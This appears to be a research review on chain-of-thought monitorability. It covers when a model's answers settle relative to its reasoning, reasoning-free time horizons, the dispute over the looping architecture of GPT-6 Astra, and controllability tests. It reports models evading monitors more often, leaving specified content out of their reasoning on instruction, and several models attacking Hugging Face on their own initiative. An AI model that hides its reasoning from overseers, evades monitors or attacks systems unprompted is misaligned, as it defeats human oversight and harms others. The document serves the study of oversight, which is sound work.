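Across the 600 outputs, the program took back accepted tokens 4,524 times, and only 220 outputs had no such reversal, so a token's first acceptance doesn't mean this model has committed to it. Asaria and colleagues found that confidence at acceptance helped to tell right from wrong answers on grade-school mathematics (AUC 0.75) but not on factual questions (0.47), so it is not a general sign of a correct answer.

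### Harder problems and later answers

None of these records shows whether an answer depended on the reasoning next to it. The August follow-up tested this on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting tasks, hard arithmetic, and problems where each result is needed for the next. The researchers replaced part of the reasoning with random tokens, held those tokens fixed at every step, and counted how often this changed the answer, compared with runs in which they held the model's own reasoning fixed. In normal runs, they also recorded the step after which the answer stopped changing. Three language models rated each problem's difficulty without seeing DiffusionGemma's output.

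On harder problems, the answer generally settled later, and damage to the reasoning changed it more often. Where damage had little effect, the answer became certain before the reasoning did, as one would expect if the reasoning were a post-hoc rationale. Where damage often changed the answer, the answer stayed uncertain until the reasoning had settled. Theory predicts this pattern if the model can compute easy answers in one pass but not hard ones. The pattern was less consistent for LLaDA, where the length of the canvas also mattered.

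The test measures timing and dependence on the same problems, so it supports using when an answer settles as a rough sign of whether the answer depends on the reasoning, at least in this model. But the result is a correlation across a small range of problems that differ in kind as well as difficulty, so an answer that settles late in a given output could still be independent of the steps.

Using random tokens also limits what the test can detect. DiffusionGemma learned to treat random tokens as gaps to fill, so replacing reasoning with them is closer to deleting it than to contradicting it. An answer that stays the same under this test might still change if the canvas contained a plausible argument for a different answer, as Cox and colleagues found with Qwen.

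## Frontier systems: how much they now solve without writing

The strongest commercial models are closed, so outsiders normally can't read their activations or edit their reasoning the way researchers did with LLaDA and Qwen. They can still test how hard a problem these models can solve without writing any steps. The harder the problems a model can solve this way, the less of its work has to appear in text, and the more often it could have its answer before it writes the first step.

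### Testing models with their reasoning switched off

Researchers collect mathematics problems and estimate how long each would take a strong student. They then have the model answer every problem immediately, without writing out its reasoning. The model's time horizon is usually the human time at which it gets half of the problems right. Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of the problems that take a student 10 minutes, 50 per cent of those that take 40 minutes and 20 per cent of those that take two hours. Its time horizon is then 40 minutes.

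OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results AISI published on December 2, Astra solved problems that would take a good competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes.

In September, OpenAI published AISI's first estimate for Astra, which was about 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on Astra's system card (OpenAI's report on its tests of the model), says the model's general abilities would suggest only 5 to 9 minutes. AISI cautioned that contamination might have inflated its estimate, since Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also had little time for testing. If the December figure is based on the same problems, contamination may have inflated it too.

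A time horizon of forty minutes of student work also doesn't show how many dependent steps Astra can carry out in one pass. Students spend much of that time on false starts and on writing things down, while a model may recognise the type of problem at once and need only a short calculation. Some problems split into parts that a network can work on at the same time. Still, if contamination doesn't explain the jump, Astra can solve many problems without the written working that earlier models needed.

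The test also does not show what Astra does when it can write out its reasoning. Its written steps may influence its answers even on problems it could have solved without them, as Qwen's did in Cox and colleagues' tests.

### The dispute over Astra's reported loops

The model's architecture may be one reason for the jump. Shortly before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, or looping. Its source said that Astra and similar models would reveal less of their thinking. The publication added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem with Astra, and that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the written reasoning legible.

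Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that a looped model can still write out a chain of thought, and that looping only adds computation before each token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, describes the final answer as the only thing a looped model puts into natural language, but that isn't true of looped models in general.

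Looping therefore differs from drafting a whole output at once. A looped model still writes from left to right and produces no draft of later text that anyone could save. If it plans ahead, looping just gives it more computation to form the plan.

The first reactions were severe. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the technique was "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to reconstruct a July incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative.

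Much of the criticism concerned later models more than Astra. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI had set the number of loops low but could easily raise it. At least one published model can be adjusted this way. Its developers varied the number of loops at random during training, and the finished model can run with 8, 32 or 64. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, worried that other companies would go further even if OpenAI didn't.

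It is uncertain whether frontier systems would gain much from looping. According to Raschka, Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that loops, uses two passes because a third brought only small improvements and made training slower and less stable. In the model that can run 64 loops, scores on a test of completing everyday texts stopped improving after about eight loops, but scores in mathematics and programming continued to rise.

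Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that monitoring models through their written reasoning was fragile and getting weaker, but said the reasons didn't depend on changes in architecture. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, then called it only a minor increase in opaque serial depth.

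Pachocki's statement doesn't confirm that Astra loops, since OpenAI could have reached the same depth with ordinary layers. Whether it loops matters less for monitoring than it may seem. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay from just before the release, endorses the argument that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model without loops.

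### How much a factor of two matters

The same essay gives an estimate, based on experiments with open models, that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double its time horizon without written reasoning. If d is the number of layers and h the time horizon, this means

$$\frac{h_2}{h_1}=\left(\frac{d_2}{d_1}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln 1.3}\approx\left(\frac{d_2}{d_1}\right)^{2.64}$$

Doubling the layers would then multiply the time horizon by about 6.2, which is close to the jump from 6 to 40 minutes.

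The match is probably a coincidence. According to the essay, the experiments had several confounders, and extra loops would probably help less than extra layers. Pachocki also compared Astra with GPT-4, a 2023 model, rather than with Astra's immediate predecessor. "Within a factor of two" covers models from half to twice as deep as GPT-4, so depth could have stayed the same or increased up to fourfold between the predecessor and Astra. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, a factor of two is not negligible.

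Researchers disagree about how much hidden depth is too much. Fabien Roger has proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if no more than 100,000 consecutive operations bypass it. By his count, GPT-3 uses about 400 per pass, so it could loop 250 times before reaching that limit. Geoffrey Irving, who has asked circuit complexity specialists about this, reports that a depth limit guarantees little unless it is very low, and calls a limit in the hundreds fake. AISI's test is a better guide than either threshold because it measures what a model can do with its depth.

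### OpenAI's explanation

Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the decline in Astra's monitorability to a jump in intelligence, rather than to the architecture or to OpenAI training directly on how the reasoning looked. On November 10, OpenAI published a study of four possible influences on monitorability: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. The study measured monitorability indirectly, through how much a model can do without written reasoning and through controllability, which is how well it can follow instructions about what its reasoning should contain.

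Unwritten ability rose with better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers measure this with perplexity, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the tokens that actually come next:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(x^i\mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1})\right)^{-1/N}$$

A model that gives the three tokens of "It is 42" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a perplexity of (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9)^(−1/3), or about 1.41. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 1.41 equally likely tokens each time.

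Getting better at predicting text could plausibly lead models to do more reasoning without writing it down, because texts often leave steps out. An answer key may show only "1,596" for a multiplication problem. A model has to work that number out in one pass or remember it to give it a high probability.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for this link. The post reports a strong correlation between a model's perplexity after pretraining and what the finished model can do without written reasoning, and calls on all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models. A correlation across models can't isolate the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger, deeper and newer. But lowering perplexity is what pretraining is for. If the link is causal, a developer can't avoid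 the side effect simply by leaving out loops.

OpenAI's study found that some architectural changes also improve unwritten reasoning, and draganover argues that changes like the one reported in Astra can add to the effect of perplexity. This evidence weakens the case for ruling out loops as a cause of Astra's jump, but it doesn't show that they caused it.

### Control over the wording of reasoning

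Researchers measure controllability by giving a model a problem and a rule about its reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, by Lee, He and colleagues, for example, a model might have to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such rules in 2.7 per cent of its reasoning texts and 61.9 per cent of its final answers. OpenAI's models used to be equally poor at controlling their reasoning. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the success rate rose from 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra.

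The effect of reinforcement learning on models' control over their reasoning seems to have reversed. In March 2026, Lee and colleagues found that models had less control after more of this training. In September, Korbak reported that Astra's control had increased during the training, unlike that of earlier models. OpenAI's November study found that both reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase control.

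One possible reason, according to Pachocki, is that current models mix their reasoning with software use and messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary between the text that training shapes and the reasoning that OpenAI tries to leave alone. A model that learns to choose its words carefully in its messages may start doing the same in its reasoning, though nobody has shown that this happened in Astra.

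OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out all its steps, and one that can avoid the word "chromosome" on request may never censor itself without being asked. Low scores don't guarantee monitorability either, because models often fail to mention a hint that influenced them, even when nobody has told them to hide it. The measures show what a model could leave out, so they are most useful as early warnings.

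OpenAI also directly tests how well monitors work. Its December 2025 paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning didn't seem to make models harder to monitor. Astra did worse than earlier models on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests, mostly because it wrote less.

Raschka doesn't find shorter reasoning alarming in itself. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, needs 80 per cent more tokens than Sol to perform about as well, and few people would call Sol much less transparent for that reason. A better model makes fewer mistakes and so has fewer to correct in writing. If the missing text was mostly dead ends, a monitor may have lost little. But dead ends can show what a model considered and rejected, which an investigator might want to know.

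### What outsiders can check

AISI's December results cover several developers' models. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated in May. When explicitly instructed to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did so better than earlier ones, but had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The result doesn't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without such instructions. In tests, recent models also evaded monitors more often than earlier ones did.

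These findings are credible because AISI doesn't sell models, but it depends on developers for access. When OpenAI released Astra, AISI hadn't been able to finish testing how well monitors work when the model acts as an agent. Researchers without special access can do even less, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off and hides most of the reasoning text from users.

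| Finding | Who measured it | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Astra solves 40-minute problems without writing | AISI | Others with special access |
| Astra controls 60.9% of its medium-length reasoning texts | OpenAI | Others with access to the full reasoning |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | OpenAI | Nobody without the design of both models |
| Unwritten ability rises as perplexity falls | OpenAI and draganover | Anyone, using open models |

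The table leaves out Greenblatt's question of whether OpenAI could raise Astra's depth with little or no further training, which only OpenAI can answer. Korbak and colleagues (2025), including Pachocki, asked developers to test monitorability and report the results. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that under the European Union's code of practice, these results go in a report to the EU's AI Office. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promises not to accept a further decline in monitorability beyond an unspecified limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned.
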